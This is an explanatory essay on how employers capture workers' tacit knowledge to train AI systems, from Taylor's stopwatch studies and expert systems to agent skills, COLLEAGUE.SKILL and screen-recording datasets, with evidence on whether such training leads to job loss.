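# How Knowledge Workers Are Used to Train the AI That May Replace Them

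## What it means to train one's own replacement

Training one's replacement means giving a successor, human or machine, the knowledge needed to take over one's work. Office staff have long done this for human successors, as when a company moves a department abroad and the departing staff teach the new ones. With AI, the successor can be software, which a company can build from the records that claims handlers, analysts and call-centre agents leave as they work. The company can also ask these workers to explain and demonstrate their tasks and correct the software until it performs well enough. Unions, courts and employers have begun to fight over whether workers must agree to this, what they should get for it and who owns the result.

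An invented case shows the steps. A woman has handled water-damage claims at a home insurer for fourteen years. Her manager asks her to write down the exceptions she makes to the claims manual, and she writes six pages. For example, the policy excludes slow leaks, but she pays when the pipe ran behind tiles and nobody living there could have seen the leak. Next, the company records her screen and calls for three months. Then a new system starts drafting decisions, and she spends the spring correcting the drafts. She turns some refusals into payments, changes some amounts, and adds explanations when she has time. By autumn she changes about one draft in thirty, and in November the insurer lays her off.

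### Knowing more than one can tell

Most of what the insurer needed from her was tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that people can ride a bicycle perfectly well without knowing how they keep their balance, or with a wrong idea of how they do it. He found the same thing in intellectual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to use them until she has practised at the bedside. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009) contains the line that economists now quote, "we can know more than we can tell".

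Codification means turning know-how into a form that other people or a machine can use, such as documents, rules, recordings or training data. The handler's six pages are a simple example. Her employer might go further and turn them into an agent skill, a reusable package of instructions, examples and scripts that an AI agent follows for one kind of task. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools or guidance for building these. It also cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. That distinction matters here because a newcomer could read all six pages and still pay the wrong claims.

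Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, identified some of the reasons why knowledge doesn't get written down. He studied physicists who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. The first Western success came in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the original work, and only after a Moscow physicist had twice come to work in the Glasgow laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) classifies the knowledge that people share on such visits. Experts conceal some of it, or a journal has no room to print it. They leave out other things because they don't realise that anyone needs to be told, which Collins calls mismatched salience. They also do some things without recognising that they matter.

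Each of the insurer's requests captured a different part of what the handler knows. Writing down exceptions yields the knowledge she is aware of, except what she takes for granted or prefers to keep to herself. Recording her work picks up habits she would never have listed. Perhaps she opens the photographs before the builder's estimate, which keeps the estimate from swaying her. Correcting drafts draws out judgements she can make only with a case in front of her. Polanyi gives the similar example of police witnesses. Any description of a face fits millions of people, so the British police of his day had witnesses pick eyes, lips and chins from a file of 550 slides to produce a rough likeness. The handler likewise cannot state the rule for a suspicious estimate but can recognise one when she sees it, and after several thousand such judgements the insurer hardly needs the rule.

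Learning from examples changed what companies could automate. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has specified, so tasks whose steps nobody could state stayed with people. The MIT economist David Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) already described machine learning as an attempt to get around it by inferring from human examples the rules that people apply without understanding them. Polanyi had observed that teaching a skill works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the teacher leaves out. A model fitted to examples can fill in these gaps roughly and with errors, whereas rule-based software had no means of doing so.

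In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor describes how the investment firm Bridgewater tried both prompting and training AI models. The firm wanted software to search masses of news and financial documents for information that might bear on its investment decisions. Gemini, Claude and GPT models were right about half the time, and better-written prompts did not help, because a prompt can include only what an expert can put into words. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85% of the time.

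People disagree about how far this can go. Economists have long suspected that their colleagues use the word "tacit" too freely, and Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a self-described sceptic's guide to it in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, and again in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to its reviewers, Collins distinguished knowledge that people can write down with effort from knowledge that lives in a group's shared practice. Much knowledge, he argued in the reply, is tacit "for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping a secret or nobody thought to mention it. He thought machines could do much of a master baker's work but lacked the shared knowledge to judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable.

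He allowed for surprises, and he was writing before today's language models existed. The handler's sense of when an exception is fair still looks partly like the baker's judgement. That sense changes with what customers, regulators and her managers will accept, so a model trained on her corrections could work well in November and be out of date two years later, with nobody left to correct it.

### Three claims in one sentence

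Anyone who says "she trained the AI that replaced her" is making three claims:

1. The worker trained the system. Her explanations, work data (the records that doing a job produces) or corrections went into it and improved it.
2. The system can do the work.
3. The job ended because of the system.

Each needs its own evidence. Training is easy to establish at first but becomes steadily harder to trace. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-support example much like the handler's. A worker replaces an unsuitable AI answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm logs the correction, stores it as an example of a good answer, pairs it with the bad answer as tuning data, adjusts the assistant on such pairs and carries the adjustment into the next assistant. When the worker leaves, the firm keeps the capability and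 she loses access to it. By then the firm may know that she contributed to the data, but it has no reliable way to measure how her contribution changed the model's behaviour, or to remove its effect.

Testing can show what a system is capable of, and the result depends heavily on what the test leaves out. The handler changes one draft in thirty, but if the insurer sends the system only routine claims, that rate is weak evidence of how it would handle a flooded basement with two insurers and a lawsuit. Bridgewater's 85% likewise measures one task, and its analysts presumably do others.

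Causation is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The insurer might have closed the handler's office anyway after a bad winter. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI can do their jobs. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Improving employee skills with AI* lists Oracle's 21,000 layoffs as "AI-driven" but attributes them to a reallocation of resources to AI. And some employers act on a forecast of what AI will do. In February 2026, Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* reported that about 40% of employers expected to cut staff as AI automates tasks, but described the technology as far from making people obsolete in many industries.

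Real cases combine these claims in different ways. O'Connor points out that AI learned to write code largely from public material, so a programmer can lose work to a system she never taught. Ford rehired veteran engineers to train its automated quality systems because the systems were performing badly. The company still needed the engineers' knowledge, and their jobs came back, at least for as long as the training takes.

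### Replacing a worker and assisting one

The insurer could have kept the handler and given her the system as a tool. Autor (2026) distinguishes this kind of collaboration from automation in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Automation removes the expertise, though labour may remain. In ride-hailing, for example, people still drive, but knowing the streets no longer earns them much. Collaboration removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting.

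*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. An "Automator" tells "any kid with a screwdriver" what to do, and mechanics' pay falls even if airlines end up hiring more of them. An "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, whose judgement still counts. The Assistant also depends on veterans' knowledge, because the airline would build it partly from a vast set of cases that experienced technicians had met in the field. A handler correcting drafts in April cannot tell from the task which kind of tool she is building, and her employer may not have decided.

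Assistance can also hurt workers. The Assistant helps novices most, which exposes experienced mechanics to new competition. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern among customer-service staff. An AI assistant shortened chats, and the time savings came mainly from the weaker agents. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore count only technologies that create new expert tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Gans describes a subtler loss in *Replaceable but Employed*. In his model, people value knowing that the output depends on them, and a credible machine alternative can take that away even when the firm keeps them on.

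Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to assist more often than it replaces, because an automatic system must be nearly flawless while an adviser need not be. This argument is reasonable for aircraft but weaker for small insurance claims, where the company already tolerates its handlers' mistakes and needs only a cheaper system that makes no more mistakes than they do. The argument also depends on AI error rates, which keep falling.

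### Four situations

What a worker can do about any of this depends on what she knows and when she learns it.

Employees who have been told their jobs will end sometimes train their successor anyway, in return for severance or a completion bonus, which is promised in advance and paid when the training is finished. They can at least negotiate the amount. Employees who have been told nothing, like the handler, teach in good faith and often believe they are improving their own tools. It is hard for them to prove afterwards that their employer hid a plan to replace them, because an employer hiding a plan looks much like one that has not made it yet.

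A third group trains AI without teaching it in the ordinary sense, because their employer records their work in the background and uses the recordings. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes call transcripts that companies label to mark their top performers, and screen-recording software that turns an employee's clicks into a program that repeats them. It cites an OECD survey in which 75% of American firms reported collecting data on their workers through monitoring tools, and nine in ten of those firms allowed no opt-out. Most of that data may never be used to train AI, but it could be, and Meta was open about recording its employees' screens and keystrokes for that purpose.

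Some professionals who have already lost a job become expert contractors. AI developers pay them by the task or hour, usually through an intermediary, to write or grade training material. They consent more clearly than the other workers discussed here, though under the pressure of having no salary. Their work puts at risk their own return to the profession and the jobs of people still in it.

### Why the employer has to ask, and why the worker might refuse

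Employers "rent" expertise, as Cullen and colleagues put it, by employing the person who has it. A contract can oblige the handler to come to work and write something about her exceptions, but it cannot oblige her to write down knowledge the insurer does not know she has. Such knowledge seems to be common. More than 80% of the American workers whom Cullen and colleagues surveyed reported know-how about clients and project management beyond what their firm had documented. Workers may overstate their own know-how, but even if many did, the share would still be large.

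O'Connor concludes that training an AI on staff expertise takes their consent and active help, and that employers can't simply send in men with stopwatches, as the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor did in American factories a century ago. She probably overstates this, because background recording, like Taylor's stopwatches, gathers a good deal without workers' help. But a recording shows what a claims handler did and seldom why, and it misses calls made from the handler's own phone. Someone who knows claims also has to say which drafts are right.

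Her reason to refuse is that her job is worth more to her than the best alternative, by an amount economists call a worker rent. After fourteen years, much of that rent comes from knowledge that this one insurer values. Once the system has that knowledge, the insurer can do without her, or can plausibly say so when she next asks for a raise. Economists have since formally modelled this incentive to refuse, and Acemoglu and colleagues write that "few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them."

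Open refusal is risky, but withholding (deliberately recording, explaining or correcting less than one could) is hard to detect. For example, a worker could write four pages instead of six. According to *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a later draft by Cullen and colleagues, workers believe they largely control how much of their knowledge an employer sees, for instance by choosing what to document and which channels to talk on. Cullen and colleagues call the knowledge that gets recorded a worker's knowledge supply.

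Workers also have reasons to cooperate. O'Connor mentions better tools, more interesting work and perhaps higher pay. Ekelhart and colleagues observe that holding back can mean giving up the assistant the office now relies on. It also achieves little if a colleague explains everything anyway.

Different kinds of evidence can establish different things. The history of earlier technologies shows what happened to workers whose employers extracted their knowledge. Measurements of deployed systems can show that a system learned from staff and how well it performs, but seldom why anyone left. Economic models predict what each side would do under stated assumptions, and experiments test whether people really hold back, usually for small stakes. Workers' testimony provides information about companies that publish nothing, but only from one side. Contracts and laws determine what workers can demand.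 Company records, when outsiders can see them, come closest to showing why a job ended.

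## Earlier cases, from Taylor's time studies to outsourcing

### Taylor and the stopwatch

Frederick Winslow Taylor learned from managing workers how much they hide. He joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in 1878, rose to gang boss, and then fought his machinists for about three years to get more work out of them. They broke their machines and told the superintendent that Taylor was overstraining the equipment. He made the men pay towards the repairs, and in many cases he eventually doubled the machines' output. Yet Taylor (1911) admitted in *Principles of Scientific Management* that when friends among the men asked his advice, he told them he would resist too in their place.

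Under the piece rate, Taylor explained, employers had a fixed idea of what each kind of worker ought to earn in a day, so once a man showed that he could work faster, they sooner or later made him do it for little or no extra pay. The men responded by "soldiering", the American word for working slowly on purpose. They studied how slowly they could go and still look busy, and the older men taught the younger ones. Taylor thought they did most of this with the aim of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done". The machinists were withholding information, though more about their pace than their methods.

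Workers also feared that faster work would put their colleagues out of a job, but Taylor thought they were mistaken. He pointed to shoemaking, where machines had made shoes so cheap that the industry employed more men than before. That is a reasonable argument about the industry as a whole, but it does little for a hand shoemaker who can't get work in the factory.

Taylor estimated that the men under him knew ten times as much as he did. They had learned their trades by word of mouth or by watching each other, and hardly anyone had written that knowledge down. To collect it, he recommended finding ten or fifteen men who were especially good at a job, preferably in different firms. An observer recorded their every motion and tool, timed each motion with a stopwatch, discarded the slow and useless ones, and combined the quickest into a single series. Foremen then taught that series to everyone.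 A planning office wrote out each worker's task at least a day ahead, with the method and the time allowed, and the worker earned a bonus of 30% to 100% if he finished on time.

Taylor's studies also produced knowledge that no worker had held before. His experiments showed that a good shoveller moved the most material with about 21 pounds on his shovel. Labourers at the Bethlehem steelworks had been bringing their own shovels, which held about 30 pounds of ore but less than 4 pounds of fine coal, so the company bought eight or ten different kinds. Taylor's group also worked out formulas for metal cutting and put them on slide rules, which machinists who knew no mathematics used to set their machines. A worker seems to have a much stronger claim to a share of the gains from motions that an observer copied from him than from a slide rule that engineers invented.

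Taylor's figures for the Bethlehem yard show how the company divided those gains. The number of labourers fell from between 400 and 600 to about 140. Each man's daily output nearly quadrupled, from 16 tons to 59, while his daily pay rose by 63%, from $1.15 to $1.88. The cost of handling a ton fell from 7.2 cents to 3.3, including the cost of the new clerks and time-study men. A Pittsburgh works then offered the ore shovellers 4.9 cents a ton, against Bethlehem's 3.2. Bethlehem refused to match it, partly because Taylor believed that "it does not do for most men to get rich too fast". Almost all of the shovellers left, but most came back within about six weeks because they had earned less in Pittsburgh's gangs.

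He was also casual about the men who lost their jobs. Only one in eight of the 75 men who loaded pig iron could meet his target, and he wrote that almost all the rest immediately got other jobs with the company. That claim covers only the pig-iron gang, not the hundreds who left the yard.

Historians trust little of Taylor's account. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, went back to primary sources and concluded that the famous pig-iron story was erroneous. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, calls the story of its hero, a labourer named "Schmidt", largely apocryphal. The yard figures also deserve caution because Taylor was selling a system. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, studied firms that adopted the system and found that their practices only superficially resembled Taylor's description,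 and that they used it mainly to coordinate their factories. Taylor certainly described a method for taking knowledge from workers, but the evidence that American factories applied it as he described is much weaker.

Workers still took the threat seriously. By 1910 the machinists' union and the American Federation of Labor were firmly against scientific management. Strikes followed at several workplaces, including the army's Watertown Arsenal and the Mare Island navy shipyard. The U.S. Congress (1915) then barred the navy from using its budget to pay any manager for time spent timing a government employee with a stopwatch. It also barred bonuses on top of wages, except for suggestions that improved a government plant or saved it money.

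### Braverman and his critics

The most influential later attack on Taylor's system came from Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had trained as a coppersmith. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) argued that the system separated planning from doing. In his account, managers collected what craftsmen knew and decided in the office how to do the work, which left the workers with less skill and less control. Taylor had described the same change as progress, in which labourers learned simple machine work, the "cheap machinist" learned to run a lathe, and the best men became teachers. Both accounts can be true of one workshop. A lower-paid man with an instruction card gets a better job, while the skilled man who used to have that job to himself loses his advantage. AI assistants that mostly help novices now threaten experienced staff in much the same way.

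Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised the theory, evidence and method behind Braverman's thesis, using the computerisation of clerical work as his main test. Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Braverman's book, recall the sociologist Michael Burawoy's complaint in 1979 that Braverman concentrated on the objective side of work. Later critics added that he had neglected how workers experience control. Case studies also found that employers controlled work in quite different ways, depending on the country and the period.

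Some critics oversimplify Braverman's argument. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought it too simple to claim that capitalism steadily pushes everyone into more menial work. The narrower point, that an employer gains bargaining power when it moves know-how out of its workers' heads, holds up fairly well against these objections. It doesn't depend on whether the average job then needs less skill, which varies by trade.

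### Record-playback machine tools

Taylor's observers had to turn a man's movements into written instructions. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric engineers in Schenectady, New York, developed a machine tool that skipped this step. It recorded the movements on tape while a machinist made a part in the usual way, and could then repeat them without him. This method, known as record-playback, is the earlier technology that most resembles today's recording of office workers' screens.

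Industry chose numerical control instead. A programmer describes the shape of the part mathematically and converts the description into cutting commands, so no machinist has to demonstrate anything. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control didn't win because it was better engineering, and that equally promising methods lost because they left skilled workers in control of production. He traced numerical control to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its market to the U.S. Air Force rather than to cost-conscious manufacturers. Lecture notes on Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* add that the military spent $62 million on development alone. The machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, partly because the engineers had assumed the software would be trivial and overlooked the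 machinists' tacit skill.

The rival explanation is that the Air Force needed parts that were very hard to make by hand. An article in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' magazine (ASME, 1958) explained that missiles and supersonic aircraft had to be strong and light, so their makers wanted to machine whole sections in one piece rather than rivet smaller parts together. A recording is only as precise as the demonstration, and a long section with complicated curves is hard to demonstrate precisely. A programmer can also change a program at a desk, without tying up a machine and a skilled worker. On this view, the Air Force accepted the high cost because it needed precision that no recording could supply.

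This explains the Air Force's choice better than everyone else's. Plenty of firms made simpler parts, and a cheap recorder might have suited them while numerical control was still expensive and unreliable. EBSCO's reference article on the subject gives weight to both explanations, crediting numerical control with solving the problem of automating general-purpose machine tools and with giving managers more control. Record-playback, by contrast, multiplied a machinist's value, which may have helped discourage managers from using it. Each new part needed a new demonstration, so the firm still needed somebody who could give one.

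Noble's book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a numerical-control company in Michigan, wrote that the big aerospace plants Noble had studied made up fewer than 10% of installations. He argued that in small job shops, the machines' main users, the new tools increased workers' skills. Kuttner had a commercial interest, but his objection is a good one, because a large plant can separate programming from cutting far more easily than a shop with a handful of people can. In the same exchange, James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but did not accept that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

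### Expert systems

In the 1980s, companies tried to capture workers' judgement as well as their movements by building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of "if this, then that" rules. The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules, ran the program on real cases and showed the specialist the results. The specialist said what was wrong, and the engineers changed the rules and tried again.

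Campbell Soup's system, built in 1985 to judge how long to cook its products, became a showpiece. One of the company's experts, Aldo Cimino, was about to retire after 44 years. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly meant the system to replace him so that it would not have to train apprentices. General Electric had done something similar in the early 1980s with David Smith, a veteran field engineer who specialised in faults in diesel-electric locomotives. The resulting program, DELTA, led repair staff through a series of questions to a diagnosis, so that they could manage without him.

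Getting the knowledge out was slow, for reasons Polanyi would have recognised. A specialist describing his own work simplifies it. He might tell the engineer that thick soups need longer, and remember an exception for one kind of can only when the program gets it wrong. So the engineer has to find missing rules one mistake at a time, and each new rule may conflict with several old ones. All of this takes up the time of the specialist, who has the least to spare.

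Interviewing specialists in this way took skill, and universities and companies set up degree and certificate courses to teach it. Many corporate IT departments lacked the skills that expert systems required and had little wish to acquire them, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, so vendors began selling software for personal computers that promised to let experts build the systems themselves. This removed the interviewer, but experts still couldn't enter rules they were unable to state. Oravec also criticises the whole approach for treating expertise as belonging to one person. Much of what Cimino knew presumably depended on other people in the plant, so interviewing him alone would not have captured it.

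Cimino had little to lose by cooperating, since he was leaving anyway. Whoever would otherwise have become his apprentice lost a job opportunity, probably without ever knowing about it. Layoff figures don't include losses of this kind. The company also takes a risk, because without apprentices it will eventually have nobody who can tell when the program is wrong.

### Outsourcing at Southern California Edison and Disney

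In the disputes of the 2010s, companies moved their information-technology (IT) work to outside contractors rather than to a new machine, and the departing employees taught the contractors' staff how to do it. Many of the new workers held H-1B visas, which let highly skilled foreigners work temporarily in the United States.

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, began handing over its IT work to contractors in August 2014. Thibodeau (2015), in *Southern California Edison IT workers 'beyond furious' over H-1B replacements*, reported about 400 layoffs and about 100 voluntary departures, and said some employees were training their successors. The company confirmed the totals to the Los Angeles Times (2015) and named the contractors as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. It denied hiring H-1B workers to replace anyone, but the denial covered only its own hiring, and the contractors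 supplied the replacements.

Hiltzik (2015), a Los Angeles Times columnist, reported that the two contractors paid their recruits an average of about $65,000 to $71,000. One laid-off worker told him that supervisors had boasted of replacing each employee with three, four or five Indian workers and still saving money. The boast makes more sense if much of the work went to India, since four people in California on those salaries would cost over a quarter of a million dollars a year. The U.S. Department of Labor later certified the IT staff for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose work to foreign trade. That certification is better evidence that outsourcing ended these jobs than a worker's recollection of what supervisors said.

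Hiltzik's sources asked to stay anonymous because their severance terms barred them from disparaging the company. Such terms limit what outsiders can learn about these cases. Ron Hira, a public policy professor at Howard University, called the phrase "knowledge transfer" an ugly euphemism for forcing people to train their replacements. NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for less immigration, published his remarks.

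Disney's layoffs were smaller but became better known. Fortune (2016) reported that Disney laid off about 250 people at a data-systems centre in Florida, and that some had to train their replacements to receive severance pay. TechCentral.ie's *Disney IT workers prepare new fight after racketeering suit falters* (2016) gives a range of 200 to 300. Orlando Weekly reported that more than 100 of the 250 were offered other positions at the company. According to the workers' complaints, as NumbersUSA summarised them, Disney gave them 90 days to train their successors before a last day of 30 January 2015, and anyone who refused would lose a bonus. Those dates put the notice around the start of November 2014, which conflicts with the January 2015 date given in Wich's *Court Upholds Disney's IT Outsourcing* (2016).

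Two of the workers, Dena Moore and Leo Perrero, sued Disney and its contractors, HCL and Cognizant, under racketeering law in January 2016. A contractor applying for H-1B visas had to show that its hiring would not "displace any similarly employed U.S. worker", and the plaintiffs argued that the companies had conspired to make false statements about this, as Harvard Law School's *Judge Rules For Disney In Immigration Related Suit* (2016) explains. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2016. HCL had stated that the new hires would not harm its own employees, which was true because the people who lost their jobs worked for Disney.

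That December a group of former employees filed a second suit, this time for discrimination. A magistrate judge refused to let it proceed as a class action, according to WDW Info's *Discrimination Lawsuit by Former Disney IT Workers Has Been Dropped*, and their lawyer eventually withdrew it. Disney called the lawsuits "completely baseless". In the Edison case, the Department of Labor opened investigations into both of the company's contractors, as LAist reported from a June 2015 letter to a member of Congress. By September it had cleared Infosys, but its inquiry into Tata was still open, according to Lynch's *DOL Clears Infosys, Closes Investigation* (2015).

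The workers in these proceedings relied on visa, racketeering and discrimination law. None of the proceedings depended on whether an employer may make severance conditional on training a successor, and the workers had no separate claim for the knowledge they handed over.

### What the comparison with AI can bear

Cooperation in these cases depended on what people still had to lose. Midvale's machinists expected to stay on under a lower piece rate, so they hid how fast they could work. Cimino was retiring, so he had less to lose by sharing what he knew. Disney had decided on the layoffs before the training began, so refusing to help would have lost its staff a bonus without saving their jobs. The training made the handover easier but did not cause the layoffs.

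Each employer also still needed people afterwards, whether labourers, locomotive repair staff or contractors' employees. The comparison with AI starts to fail here. A Disney employee who trained a successor prepared one person for the job, and that person could quit or ask for a raise. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for, and the model may do the work of people who never taught it anything. Since a model can also fill some of the gaps in what people teach it, firms may need their experts for a shorter time than earlier employers needed their machinists.

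Taylor's system also created office work, because somebody had to time the jobs, write the instruction cards and keep the records. Many of today's knowledge workers do the kind of planning and paperwork that his factories moved off the shop floor, and companies now want to automate that work. In an article on Japanese food manufacturing, summarised by Anderson and colleagues, Satomi Mikamoto asks what will happen to work when AI software takes over the planning too.

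An analyst's judgement is harder to observe than a shoveller's movements, which favours today's workers. O'Connor, in The Straits Times, expects this to give experienced staff far more leverage over the next few years than they realise. Record-playback partly supports her view, since machinists stayed valuable as long as each part needed a new demonstration. But their employers chose a different method over record-playback.

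## How a system learns from staff, and what measured deployments show

General Electric's record-playback machine could reproduce only the part that a machinist had just made. Software can now apply a recording of one task to similar tasks. A company can also use written procedures, past conversations that it has labelled by how well they went, and the corrections that staff make to a system's drafts. Each of these sources captures a different part of what a worker knows. Some require the worker's help, but a company can use others without her knowledge.

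### Written procedures

A company can put its written procedures to use without changing an AI model. In a retrieval system, software searches the firm's documents for each question and passes the best-matching passages to the model, which bases its answer on them. If an answer is wrong because a document is wrong, somebody edits the document.

Agent skills don't require changing the model either. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task needs them, so one agent can draw on a large library. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of engineers who write down how they troubleshoot a system. It describes precision as the strength of this approach, since an expert can specify which exceptions and safety rules apply.

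This writing helps agents a lot. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 87 tasks, with and without human-curated skills. On three setups, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the curated skills raised the share of tasks agents completed by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills.

By October, the evidence that agents needed something only people could supply had weakened. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a generic skill. On SkillsBench tasks, agents using its skills passed 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with none. The method came first in software engineering, media production and mathematics, but not in finance or office work. Improving a skill automatically presumably requires some way to score each attempt. Programmers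 can run tests on their code, but an insurer has no such test for whether it was right to pay for a leak behind the tiles. So the written knowledge of people like the claims handler will probably keep its value longer than a programmer's.

Written procedures tend to leave out their authors' doubts. *Notes2Skills* (2026) addresses this problem in laboratory notebooks, where a scientist may write that a step seems to help. An instruction to perform the step would be worse than the original note, because the uncertainty was part of the scientist's judgement. The system therefore links each instruction to its source entry and records how certain the author was. The same problem arises when a claims handler writes "I usually pay these" and the resulting skill reads "pay these".

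Writing new procedures requires workers' help, so some employers order them to give it. Futurism, citing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes Chinese workers whose bosses told them to document their workflows in painstaking detail so that AI agents could eventually automate tasks. Companies can also use the manuals, weekly reports, emails and chat messages that staff have already written in the ordinary course of their jobs.

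### COLLEAGUE.SKILL and the reaction in China

On 30 March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a free tool for doing this to one named person. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* reports that Zhou told a Chinese news outlet he had built it on a whim in under four hours. He meant it for when a colleague quits and leaves behind many documents that nobody maintains.

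*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. The user names the colleague, adds a short description if they like, and supplies material such as chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots. The software can collect some of this itself from workplace apps such as Slack and its Chinese equivalents, Feishu and DingTalk. A language model then extracts how the person works, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and how the person communicates. These go into separate files, and an AI agent can load both or only the one about work. In the paper's workplace example, an engineer's code review habits become a checklist that puts security checks such as authentication ahead of minor matters.

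The colleague doesn't have to take part. Zhou and colleagues write that responsible use requires the person's explicit participation, but leave consent and lawful use to a review outside the software.

The COLLEAGUE.SKILL paper doesn't claim that a skill reproduces a person or improves anyone's work, and it says only later studies can show whether a skill built from a reviewer catches the same problems as the reviewer. *mimeo* (2026) describes a similar tool for public figures that checks quotations against the source text and drops any that don't match. The published description of COLLEAGUE.SKILL mentions checks on coverage and links to sources but no matching of quotations, so a skill could attribute words to a colleague who never wrote them. By late May the project had about 18,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measure interest rather than use.

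One company's experience suggests what such a clone could do as of last spring. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that a gaming company in Shandong province built an AI system from the chat logs and documents of a human-resources specialist who had left, and did not hire anyone in her place. She had agreed to it and found it "kind of fun". The system answered routine questions, drafted meeting invitations and made spreadsheets, and a colleague called it "a bit dumb". It took over some of her tasks using knowledge she had supplied, but she had already left, so she didn't lose her job to it. It may instead have taken the place of a new hire, much as Campbell's expert system did away with an apprenticeship.

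Many Chinese workers were still alarmed. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that some companies routinely require employees to submit skills, and notes that people who write detailed reports and reflect on their work become easier to replace. Within days of the tool's success, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a counter-tool called "anti-distillation skill". A worker gives it the document the company has asked for, and it returns a version that looks complete and professional but lacks the expertise. China Daily tried it on some advice about writing feature articles. The original advice was to open with a character in a specific scene and let the character's dialogue or a decision bring out the theme. The tool replaced this with a statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

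The tool drew more than 4 million views, according to Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026). Another tool, "keep-a-hand.skill", helps workers decide which standard procedures to surrender and which harder judgements to keep. Both tools automate withholding, but they work only on documents that the worker hands over, while COLLEAGUE.SKILL can read chat logs that the company already holds. A company could also detect a hollow skill by comparing an agent's performance with and without it, as SkillsBench did. The 4 million views are therefore better evidence of how workers felt than of how much knowledge they managed to keep.

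People went on to make skills of bosses, academic supervisors and celebrities. After the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on university admissions, several developers built simulators of him from public material. They put the resemblance at 50 to 60 percent, according to The World of Chinese, though it's hard to know what that figure measures. Zheng Jianan, a product manager whom Hou interviewed, pointed out that even with better extraction, a clone stays as it was when it was made, while the person keeps learning.

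### Recordings of screens, mice and keyboards

Recordings can capture steps that nobody would think to write down. The recorder in *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for training agents that operate a computer, runs in the background on a person's machine and saves a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which describes the buttons, menus and text fields on display. Software then turns the recording into a list of steps, each of which pairs a screenshot with the action that came next. A model learns to predict the action from the screenshot.

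OpenCUA pairs each click with the last distinct screenshot from before the mouse started to move. In a screenshot taken at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the right button, so the model can learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be. OpenCUA also discards the mouse movement, except for where it begins and ends.

A company can also have an AI agent write a skill from a recording, which doesn't require training a model. *Work2Skill* (2026) takes this approach, and OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill are features of the same type. The paper uses the example of a reimbursement claim. A request to submit one doesn't specify which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before sending, but someone who demonstrates the task shows all of this. The agent that writes the skill starts from the log of actions and looks at images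 or video clips where a step is unclear. It then replaces the details of the particular case with general instructions and adds checks that each stage worked.

The researchers collected 350 demonstrations, totaling about eight and a half hours, and tested four models with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised average scores by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The benchmark tasks took a person a minute or two, and the main test used the same tasks that people had demonstrated. The gains show that an agent can get useful procedures from recordings of people, but they are weaker evidence about jobs in which each case differs from the last.

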